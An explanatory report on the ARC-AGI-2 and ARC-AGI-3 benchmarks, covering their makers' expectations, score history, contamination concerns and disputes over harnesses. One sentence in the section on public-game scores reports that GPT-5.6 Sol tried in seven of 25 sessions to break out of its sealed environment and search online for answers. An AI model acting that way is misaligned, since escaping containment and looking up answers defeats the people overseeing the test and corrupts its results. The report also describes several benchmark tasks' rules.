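# When François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation expected ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 to be solved

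## The ARC-AGI tests, their makers, and what counts as solving one

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. Every version is designed to be solvable by ordinary people without training but difficult for AI systems. François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras software library, introduced the first version in 2019 to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve a new kind of problem without having learned its solution beforehand. ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. By the end of 2026, AI systems had caught up on both, at least by some measures.

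In their technical reports, Chollet and his colleagues did not say when they expected either test to be solved. Their expectations have to be inferred from score estimates, prize rules and their reasons for thinking the puzzles would be hard for AI.

Chollet started the ARC Prize competition in June 2024 with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, and the two funded it themselves. Greg Kamradt ran the first year's contest with Bryan Landers. In January 2025, ARC Prize (2025) announced that it was becoming a non-profit foundation, with Kamradt as president and Chollet, Knoop and Kamradt on its board. The foundation wants to steer research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn whatever people can learn, and do so as efficiently as a human. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper on the third test (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), lists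 Hunter Henry as lead environment designer, eight more people who built environments, and Chollet as benchmark designer.

### A grid task and a game

An ARC-AGI-2 task consists of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The test-taker usually sees two to five demonstration pairs, each made up of an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule turns it into. The test-taker must then produce the output grid for a new input. The tasks require only notions that small children already have, such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, and don't depend on language or facts about the world.

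One task, e3721c99, contains coloured rectangles with holes in them alongside other shapes. The rectangles work like the legend on a map, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes, and a shape with three holes takes the colour of the rectangle with three. The main difficulty is recognizing that the rectangles are a legend. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test, no leading reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers) had solved this task. The models looked for symmetries and mirror images, and even identified which elements connected, but they did not interpret the rectangles as symbols.

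ARC-AGI-3 drops the demonstrations. Its tasks are small turn-based video games made by human designers, and ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player has to learn by playing how each game works and what counts as winning. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. When OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra played it with access to programming tools, it began with a program for finding its way through the maze, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols move. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes on them.

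### Hidden tasks, two guesses and the human baselines

A test of novelty stops working once its answers are in the training data, so the foundation keeps most of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks secret. It has three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public set. The foundation uses the semi-private set to score commercial models through their online interfaces, which carries a small risk of leaks because the tasks pass through other companies' computers. It uses the private set only for final contest scores and never lets it leave the competition's own offline servers. The foundation is cautious because of its experience with the first test. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that four rounds of competition on the same 100 private tasks had disclosed about 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the tasks.

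The system submits two output grids for each test input and gets credit if either one matches the answer exactly. It gets a second guess because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and a puzzle is occasionally badly made. Human testers had to meet the same standard.

Those testers were 407 people who attended 90-minute sessions in a conference room. The foundation paid them $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task solved. Between two and ten people tried each task that ended up in the test, and at least two of them solved it. The statement that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-2 rests only on this, so it doesn't imply that any individual tester came close to 100%. ARC Prize reported in its launch post that the average tester scored 60%, and Chollet and colleagues later gave a figure of 66%, counted over all attempted test grids.

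The usual pass mark, 85%, is stricter than it looks. It comes from ARC-AGI-1. Knoop told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that 85% was the lower bound of the human average on that test. The foundation kept the mark when it moved to harder puzzles, on which the average person scores about 20 points lower than the mark.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. An AI that matches this baseline has therefore matched the typical successful player, which is again a somewhat higher bar than matching the typical person.

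### Three dates for one word

"Solved" can mean at least three things here, and they happened months apart.

The easiest to reach is a commercial model passing 85% on ARC-AGI-2, whatever the price. That happened on 23 April 2026, thirteen months after the launch, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported a verified score of exactly 85.0%. The price was in fact modest. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives it as $1.87 per task, against $13.62 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had stopped just short at 84.6%. ("Whatever the price" has a limit in practice, since ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.)

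To win the Grand Prize, the competition's largest award, a team under the 2025 rules had to score 85% on the private set with no internet access, at a cost of about $2.50 per task, and then make its code freely available. The hardware limit was tighter, at roughly $50 of computing for 240 tasks, or about 20 cents each. GPT-5.5 would have met the $2.50 limit but was ineligible because OpenAI runs it on its own servers and does not publish it. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the prize was unclaimed and that the best entry had scored 24%. On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

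For that last contest, the scores are better evidence than the prize of whether the test was solved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had announced that, because this was the format's final year, the Grand Prize would go to the top entry whatever its score, with a separate bonus for passing 85%. The Grand Prize would therefore have been awarded in December 2026 even if the winner had scored 40%.

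The remaining sense of "solved" applies to ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out an unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person. On 3 September 2026, a little over five months after the test's launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, though its overall score depended heavily on the software around the model. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported a score of just 0.43% on the games for GPT-5.5, which had recently reached 85% on the grid puzzles. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-3's own Grand Prize was still unclaimed in December.

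ARC-AGI-2 was therefore solved in either April or December 2026, depending on who had to solve it and under what conditions. Anyone judging the founders' expectations first has to decide what counts as solving the test. The same ambiguity affects the one earlier case in which they gave something like a timescale.

### What happened to the first test

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose for years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks with program search, which means trying combinations of simple operations until one reproduces the demonstrations. By early 2024, Chollet and colleagues write, the best score was around 34%, although language models had grown more than 10,000 times larger in the meantime. Those models did much worse than the specialised systems, with OpenAI's GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and its successor GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. The often-repeated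 "four years to go from 0% to 5%" refers only to the GPT models.

In June 2024, Patel asked Chollet what he would conclude if the biggest model a year later scored 80% on ARC. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a large language model (LLM) would do it, but he did not rule it out. If one did, he said, one would have to look at how it got there, because training on millions of similar puzzles would still be a form of memorisation. A model that could "adapt on the fly" to tasks unlike anything in its training data would change his mind. Knoop told Patel, "My prior is that ARC is going to take years to solve," and did not expect anyone to claim the prize that year.

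Six months later OpenAI previewed a reasoning model called o3. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted Chollet's announcement of 20 December that o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and that a version using 172 times as much computing had scored 87.5%.

If the exchange is taken at face value, this refuted Chollet, because Patel had named a score and a deadline, and the larger run beat the score with half the time to spare. In Chollet's defence, the run that stayed within the leaderboard's limit scored below 80%, and the version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released did worse than the preview that had passed 80%, scoring 53% on its medium setting. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, which sounds like the memorisation Chollet had warned about. That defence is weak because the public set held 400 tasks, not millions,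 and the foundation publishes training tasks so that systems can learn the basic concepts from them.

The better defence is that o3 succeeded by doing what Chollet had said was missing. In June he had complained about frozen models, which answer questions from fixed training. The most successful language-model entry of the time, by Jack Cole, retrained itself on each puzzle before answering, and Chollet told Patel that this was why it worked. This is a form of test-time adaptation, in which a system searches, reasons or retrains itself on the problem in front of it. ARC Prize put o3 in the same family, describing it as a language model combined with a reasoning engine.

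That is fair, but it doesn't make Chollet's forecast right. Patel had put to him the view, common among believers in scale, that adaptation would be fairly simple to add to a large model. Chollet replied that adaptation was not a technical detail but "everything." He seems to have been right that it mattered most, but wrong about how long it would take. Knoop's forecast of "years" is harder to judge because nobody won the Grand Prize on ARC-AGI-1. The best eligible entry of 2024 reached 53.5%, and the foundation then retired the puzzles from competition.

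Chollet changed his view in response to o3. In June he had told Patel that scaling up a language model made it more skilled but no more intelligent. He now called o3 "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". By March 2025 his foundation was crediting ARC-AGI-1 with having identified the moment when AI moved beyond pure memorisation, and it said o3 marked the step from "zero to one" on fluid intelligence.

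The foundation's remaining objection was that systems like o3 were inefficient. It wrote that they still needed a good deal of human supervision in training to adapt to new domains, and that they were expensive. The cheaper o3 preview cost about $200 per task, compared with $17 for a paid human tester. From then on, the foundation published a cost next to every score.

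## ARC-AGI-2: what the founders expected in 2025 and how it was beaten in 2026

### Estimates for o3, and no date

Three months before ARC-AGI-2's release, Chollet estimated how o3 would score on it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the post that announced o3's scores on the first test, he wrote that early data suggested the second would be much harder for o3, "potentially reducing its score to under 30% even at high compute". He added that a smart human with no training would still score over 95%.

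By the launch in March 2025, the estimate had come down. ARC Prize expected the cheaper o3 preview to score about 4%, and the version that cost thousands of dollars per task to score perhaps 15–20%. It based these figures on ARC-AGI-1 tasks carried over into the new test.

Both are estimates of what one existing model, o3, would score. Chollet made no claim about o3's successors, so his "under 30%" was not a forecast that AI would struggle with the puzzles for years. Neither his post nor the launch announcement gave a date for when AI would solve them.

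Nobody could check the 15–20% figure directly, because OpenAI never released the preview. The closest check was in April 2025, when ARC Prize tested the released o3 on its "high" setting. The model returned answers to only 15 of the 120 semi-private tasks and got 6% of those right, or about one task. The foundation warned that this score was unrepresentative, since the tasks a model finishes tend to be the easier ones, and that it was at best an upper bound. The "under 30%" estimate therefore seems correct for o3, and 15–20% may have been too high.

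The other systems of that spring did no better. In the table that Chollet and colleagues compiled on 14 May 2025, the top score was 3.0%, shared by o3 on its medium setting and the smaller o3-mini. Icecuber, the program that had won the 2020 contest, scored 1.6%, ahead of OpenAI's o1-pro at 0.9%. Chollet and colleagues advised readers to ignore such differences, because they treated any score below 5%, or six tasks out of 120, as noise from lucky guesses and crude shortcuts. Every score in the table fell below that threshold. The foundation had listed o3-mini at 0.0% in March, compared with 3.0% in the May table.

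### Why the puzzles were hard for reasoning models

Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, well before reasoning models existed, and one early aim was to prevent brute-force solutions. Chollet and colleagues found that entries to the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force program search. The designers removed every task solved this way and wrote puzzles with longer rules, which are much harder to find by blind search. A program with 100 basic operations has 100 candidates to try if the rule is a single operation, but 100 million if the rule is a chain of four.

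The designers also studied where reasoning models went wrong and wrote new tasks to target those failures. ARC Prize reported that the models could reliably find and apply rules when a puzzle had only one or very few that held across the whole grid. They failed when shapes stood for something else, as in the legend puzzle e3721c99, or when several rules interacted. In task 898e7135, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one at a time, and each object's position depends on where the last one went, so the solver can't skip ahead.

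The remaining weakness was with rules that change with context, as in task b5ca7ac4. The grid contains several outlined shapes, which move to the sides and stack up there. The colour of each shape's outline determines which side it moves to. The stacking is easy to notice by comparing the input with the output, but to produce the answer, a model must also compare the shapes on each side and find the colour rule. One shape on the wrong side makes the whole grid wrong. Chollet and colleagues thought that current systems might well discover the stacking but would have trouble with the condition. Human testers took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete a task.

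ARC-AGI-2's puzzles were written around the failures of early-2025 models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. Later models might not have the same weaknesses. The puzzles' design therefore explains the low opening scores better than it supports any expectation about how long the test would last.

The founders also argued more generally that scale alone would not help. In December 2024, Chollet described a language model as a store of millions of small programs, from which a prompt fetches whichever one fits. On this view, a bigger model has a bigger store, but a new puzzle needs a program that isn't there, so the system has to assemble it from parts on the spot. He thought o3 could do this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, and that no amount of extra computing would have got the same results from GPT-4. "Further progress is about new ideas," he wrote. The launch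 scores fitted his argument well enough. GPT-4.5, a very large model without the reasoning step, scored 0.0%.

ARC Prize conceded that brute-force search could eventually solve the puzzles, given unlimited time and resources. It said that this "would not represent true intelligence", and that beating ARC-AGI-2 took high efficiency as well as adaptability. A very expensive score of 85% would therefore not have shown that the founders were wrong. For comparison, the foundation said it had paid its human testers about $17 per task, and it believed that the true human cost was more like $2 to $5.

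### Eleven months from noise to 85%

Scores rose above the noise range during 2025. When ARC Prize (2025) published its review of the year on 5 December, Knoop reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that the startup Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Later that month, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though on the public tasks. IntuitionLabs, a technology company that tracks the scores, lists 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. GPT-5.5 passed the mark in April.

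| When | System | Score | Cost per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | not listed | semi-private |
| December 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% | $0.20 | private |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | semi-private |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about $30 | semi-private |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | 75% | under $8 | public |
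| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | semi-private |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 | semi-private |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% | contest limits | private |

Poetiq's system is an example of what Knoop called a refinement loop. In a typical loop, software asks a model for many candidate solutions to a puzzle, checks them against the demonstration pairs, and tells the model what went wrong so it can try again, until one candidate reproduces every pair. Poetiq's system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at nearly forty times the cost. Knoop thought commercial models were doing something similar inside their chains of reasoning. On one task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) to reach the answer, while Deep Think used 138,000.

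Knoop's review also gives probably the best explanation of why the test was beaten so quickly. He argued that reasoning systems could by then reliably automate any kind of task if the underlying model already knew enough about the domain and something in the task let the system check its own work. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles allow this checking by design, because a system can test any proposed rule against the demonstration pairs. Public ARC puzzles, available since 2019, supplied much of the domain knowledge.

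The claim that scale was not enough was right if it meant only larger models without reasoning, but o3 had already shown that before ARC-AGI-2 came out. There is much less support for the broader claim that the reasoning models of 2025 would also need some further new idea, because the systems that went from 3% to 85% were later members of the same family. Refinement loops could count as the new idea, and Knoop gave them a lot of credit. However, by his own account they extend what a chain of reasoning already does, and a year earlier Chollet had described o3 as a search over such chains.

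The expectation was still wrong even with the concession about brute force, because GPT-5.5's solution was efficient by the foundation's own standard. It cost $1.87 per task, about a ninth of what the foundation had paid its human testers and slightly less than the low end of its $2 to $5 range for the true human cost.

### The open competition

Progress under contest conditions was slower. In 2025 the contest drew 1,455 teams, and the foundation guaranteed $125,000 in progress prizes whether or not anyone reached 85%. The winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip company Nvidia, competed as NVARC and scored 24.03%, while the runners-up scored 16.53%. Nvidia describes the winning entry as a version of a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which is very small by commercial standards.

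In December 2024 Chollet promised to keep the Grand Prize running until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%, so it returned in 2026. Shortly before the contest opened in March, ARC Prize was still promising the prize to the top scorer. The later official rules instead give the $275,000 Grand Prize to the best written account of a solution, which judges mark from 0 to 5 on each of six equally weighted criteria. These rules set no minimum score.

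The 85% mark remained only as the threshold for a $150,000 bonus, which the foundation said it would carry over to 2027 if nobody earned it. This is the closest the rules come to a dated expectation, and it is only a weak indication of one. But it shows that in March 2026, the same month GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3%, the organisers were still planning for the possibility that no open entry would reach 85% that year.

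Faisal reports that four teams shared the bonus and that Chen, who competed as Fields Model, finished first. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The winning score was 67 points higher than the year before.

### Engineering or ideas

In the December 2025 review, Knoop wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy, but that progress on efficiency "remains bottlenecked by science and ideas". In other words, he expected somebody to reach 85% soon by improving known methods, but thought that reaching it for 20 cents a task would take a discovery.

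The first half held up well. Commercial models closed the gap in under five months, with no visible change in the kind of system used. The companies don't publish their training methods, so outsiders can't rule out a secret discovery, but the results can be explained without one.

Efficiency is harder to judge. Commercial prices fell much faster than one would expect if the problem required new science. In December 2025, a score of 54% cost about $30 per task. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 85% for $1.87 per task, about one-sixteenth of the earlier price. That was still about nine times the 20 cents per task that NVARC had spent.

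Some of the work on small systems does look like new ideas. The 2025 paper prize went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a network of only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than twice o3's score in May. NVARC combined one recent idea with a lot of engineering. It used parts based on this model, an improved version of the 2024 winners' method, and a lot of synthetic training data. Faisal reports that by the end of 2026, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

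Other gains came from combining old ideas. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for the shortest set of instructions that accounts for a puzzle's demonstrations, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. On its own, it solved 13.33% of the public tasks, at $0.000035 each. It ran through all 240 hidden contest tasks in under five minutes, leaving nearly all the computing allowance for NVARC's entry from the year before. Together, the two systems scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Chollet had long recommended combining program search with neural networks.

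Faisal attributes the 2026 results in general to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, neither of which was new. So Knoop's second judgement was at best half right, because contestants did need better methods than they had in December 2025, but they found them within a year, largely by building on approaches he already knew about. His distinction is also so loose that anyone could call a clever combination of search and learning "science" and count the prediction as true.

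### How much the models had already seen

Another possible explanation for the rise is that the models had trained on ARC data. Knoop raised this in the December review. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation found the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in the model's reasoning. ARC files do use 3 for green and 6 for magenta, but the foundation's testing software sends only the numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently recognised the format from its training data. Knoop wrote that he believed a new kind of overfitting was helping models on both grid tests, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell".

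Ordinary overfitting means memorising the answers, which the hidden sets largely prevent. Chen's 91.25% came from the private set, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's contest, describes as "theoretically free from leakage". Knoop meant a subtler kind of overfitting, in which a model trained on large amounts of public material can do well on hidden puzzles it has never seen because they are similar enough to the public ones. The foundation unintentionally made this easier when it matched its public and hidden evaluation sets closely in difficulty so that scores on one would predict scores on another.

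Knoop was "not precisely sure how much" this helped, and the foundation gave no figure. The colour codes are weak evidence on that point, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. They show only that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material, which is unsurprising because 1,000 training tasks are public.

Two results suggest that practice was not the main cause. NVARC trained heavily on synthetic puzzles but scored only 24%, so exposure alone did not get a small model a high score, although a large one might have learned more from the same material. Poetiq added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro without retraining it, so the gain came from how the software used the model, not from additional ARC data. The software may still have merely drawn on the model's familiarity with ARC more reliably. Running the models again with the colour codes shuffled, or with the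 grids in an unfamiliar notation, would separate the two explanations better than anything in the 2025 review.

Knoop saw reasoning models' ability to overfit to hidden puzzles as a sign of real progress rather than simple cheating, because a system that only memorised could not have done it. The models could adapt to tasks some distance from anything in their training, as long as they knew the general domain.

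## ARC-AGI-3: an expected need for new ideas, and a near-perfect score within six months

### What the founders predicted

ARC-AGI-3 was partly a response to that overfitting. Only 25 of its games are public, and the foundation treats them as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private and 55 are private, and the designers deliberately made these hidden games unlike the public ones. To check originality, Henry and colleagues considered two games too similar if one program could solve both in half the code that two separate solutions would need.

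In December 2025, while the ARC-AGI-3 games were still in production, Knoop wrote of the benchmark in ARC Prize's review of the year that "we think it will require new ideas!" He did not say which ideas, or how long it would take to find them. The only example in his post, a way to separate a model's knowledge from its reasoning, was about AGI in general.

The technical report also made two forecasts about harnesses, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes or memory and passes on its actions. Henry and colleagues expected "significant progress on harness innovation" in 2026, and they expected the best general ideas to end up inside commercial models. They gave chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, as a precedent. It began as a technique applied to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

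The first of these forecasts includes a year, but it is about software and doesn't cover when AI would match people at the games. At the launch event, Chollet and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed how to measure intelligence, but ARC Prize mentions no forecast from either of them in its announcement.

The competition rules are only weak evidence of when the organisers expected ARC-AGI-3 to be solved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%, with the prize carrying over to the next year if nobody won it, so the organisers were evidently prepared for the test to outlast 2026. But the foundation's testing policy, as it stood in November 2026, describes releasing a new version of ARC-AGI roughly every year, so they did not need any version to last long.

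### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 is scored by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which counts only actions that affect the game. A system can think for any length of time, or run code, without adding to that count.

The scorer first calculates a score for each level. It divides the human baseline (the median successful player's number of actions) by the AI's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring, an AI that took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 50%, which Henry and colleagues thought was too generous.

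The scorer then averages the level scores within each game, giving later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on every level except one, where it takes twice as many actions. The game score is 95% if the slow level is the first and 75% if it is the fifth. The final result is the average over all games.

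Scores are also capped in two ways. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes four of five levels gets at most 67%, however quickly it played them. The second cap limits the credit for beating the human baseline on a level, but the version of the report dated 20 April 2026 is inconsistent about the limit. The text gives a maximum of 115% per level, while the printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows about 132%.

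The discrepancy matters because a system can make up for levels where it takes too many actions with levels where it takes few. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fifth level, but comfortably beats it on the other four, scores 85% for the game under the rule in the text and 96.5% under the formula. Under either rule, a score near 100% doesn't mean the AI kept up with people on every level.

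To save money, the foundation also stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Henry and colleagues call the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. That is true of the score for that level, but the system also loses any score it could have earned on later levels, which carry more weight.

By this measure, most people don't score 100% either. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans can solve everything means only that at least two testers finished each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the formula should produce an average well below 100%, because the baseline comes only from people who finished the level.

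### From half a percent to 99.9%

| 2026 | System | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | 0.5% | none |
| Around 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | none |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | none |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
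| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

All of these scores come from the semi-private games, and the two columns show ARC Prize's two setups. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. The foundation had only one setup before September, and the table lists those earlier scores under Standard, although the prompt's wording changed over time. ARC Prize's *Results* gives Fable 5.2's 97.72% without naming a harness, but its figures for the Google and OpenAI models match their Provider Adapter scores.

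Scores stayed close to zero for about two months and then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model had completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. Its score was about twenty times that of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than two months before.

Most models still score low on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and 0.42% on the same tests. When the leading systems use the Provider Adapter, their ARC-AGI-3 scores are now too close to tell them apart, but still far above those of nearly all other models.

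Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the offline competition with 72.56%, which left the $700,000 prize unclaimed. The same team had won a trial contest in August 2025 with 12.58%, on different hidden games, using a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. By June 2026, according to ARC Prize, the team was using an open model with 27 billion parameters that wrote and ran Python code as it played. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hindered the model and that it did better when it improvised.

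### Scores on the public games

Several developers have reported even higher scores than these on the 25 public games. The foundation excludes such scores from its official leaderboard because anyone can study the public games beforehand. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

The most informative of these results came from the developer Jeremy Berman in August. According to *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a general coding environment, one command for making moves and a log of what had happened so far. He wrote no code for the games and did not tell the model to build any tools. Opus 5 scored 96.2%, compared with its official 30.2% on the semi-private games, and the whole run cost $540.

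Opus 5 wrote 269 programs along the way, about 12,700 lines in total. It built working simulators for nine of the games, which let it try moves without using actions. Berman also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the same environment, where it scored 73.7% and took about three times as many actions as Opus 5. In seven of its 25 sessions, Sol tried to break out of its sealed environment to look for answers online.

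Berman's result doesn't show what Opus 5 would have scored on hidden games. The public games had been online for four months before Anthropic released the model, so it may have seen material about them in training. But a general coding environment contains no more information about the games than the official prompt, which made it awkward for the foundation to dismiss all harnesses as outside help.

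### The argument about harnesses

In March the foundation had insisted that the official leaderboard would use no harness. Henry and colleagues wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who had built software around it, and argued that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". Each model got the same short prompt and no tools.

They supported this with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses while looking at only three public games, and the foundation then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. Henry and colleagues took this as clear evidence that gains on familiar games don't carry over to new ones.

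The example is weaker than they suggest. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the report says the researchers worked from, so by the report's account the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The Duke harness let the model use Python to search a record of its earlier moves, and wasn't full of tips about particular games.

OpenAI's reply of 29 July concerned memory too. In May, the foundation had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to recurring reasoning errors, as The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI's engineers studied GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the same way and concluded that the foundation's software caused much of the trouble. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had a record of its moves but not of the plan behind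 them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages, including Sol's findings from the start of the game.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. (Some coverage compared 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which exaggerates the effect because that score comes from the semi-private games.)

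According to The Decoder, the foundation first answered that it used one method without provider-specific settings to compare models fairly. Chollet then ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed "general-purpose API settings available to all API users", as quoted in Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026). An API is the interface through which other programs use a model. OpenAI's two settings were clearly permitted under this distinction.

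The foundation changed its rules between 25 July, when its leaderboard page named no harnesses, and 3 September, when it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, one for each of two setups. Its testing policy now says that the setups "answer different evaluation questions" and that the foundation reports their results separately. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records a smaller change around the start of June, when the foundation reworded the prompt to invite models to leave themselves notes.

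OpenAI was right about the main point. Deleting a model's reasoning after each move is itself a choice about the harness, and a strange one for a test of learning over time, since human testers could remember their earlier thoughts. The foundation kept the more defensible part of its rule, which leaves tools such as code execution off by default and puts custom-built systems on a separate community leaderboard.

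### How Astra played

ARC Prize's analysis of Astra shows that memory strongly affected its score. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at the medium reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly affected the score. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning with the Standard harness.

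Retained reasoning alone doesn't easily explain that, because a model with reasoning switched off should have little reasoning to retain. A good summary of earlier moves may have helped more.

Constantin is right to warn against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two models used different setups. But the headline overstates the harness's effect. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings in OpenAI's July experiment. With the Standard harness, moving from Sol to Astra raised the official score by 55 points. The harness and the model both made a large difference, and neither alone would have produced the 99.9% score.

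Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. That figure presumably comes from the Provider Adapter runs, because a model ahead on nearly all levels could not have scored as low as 62.7%.

The foundation highlighted how Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules for how the game works, which the foundation calls a compact symbolic world model. Astra also invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. Rules like these let a player work out the result of a move without making it, which saves actions. Opus 5 had done much the same in Berman's experiment by writing simulators in code.

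### Whether it took new ideas

Both forecasts about harnesses came true. Outside researchers made rapid progress, and in December the foundation gave first place in its paper contest to Alexis Fox and colleagues for a method that lets a model search its full history with code. Fox was also an author of the Duke harness, which the foundation had used in March to argue against harnesses.

The forecast that good ideas would move into commercial models was also correct, though not quite in the way Henry and colleagues described. OpenAI's two settings were already part of its products, and the foundation's own software had left them out. Astra's shorthand fits the forecast better, because it does some of the work inside the model that the Duke harness and Berman's environment had done in Python.

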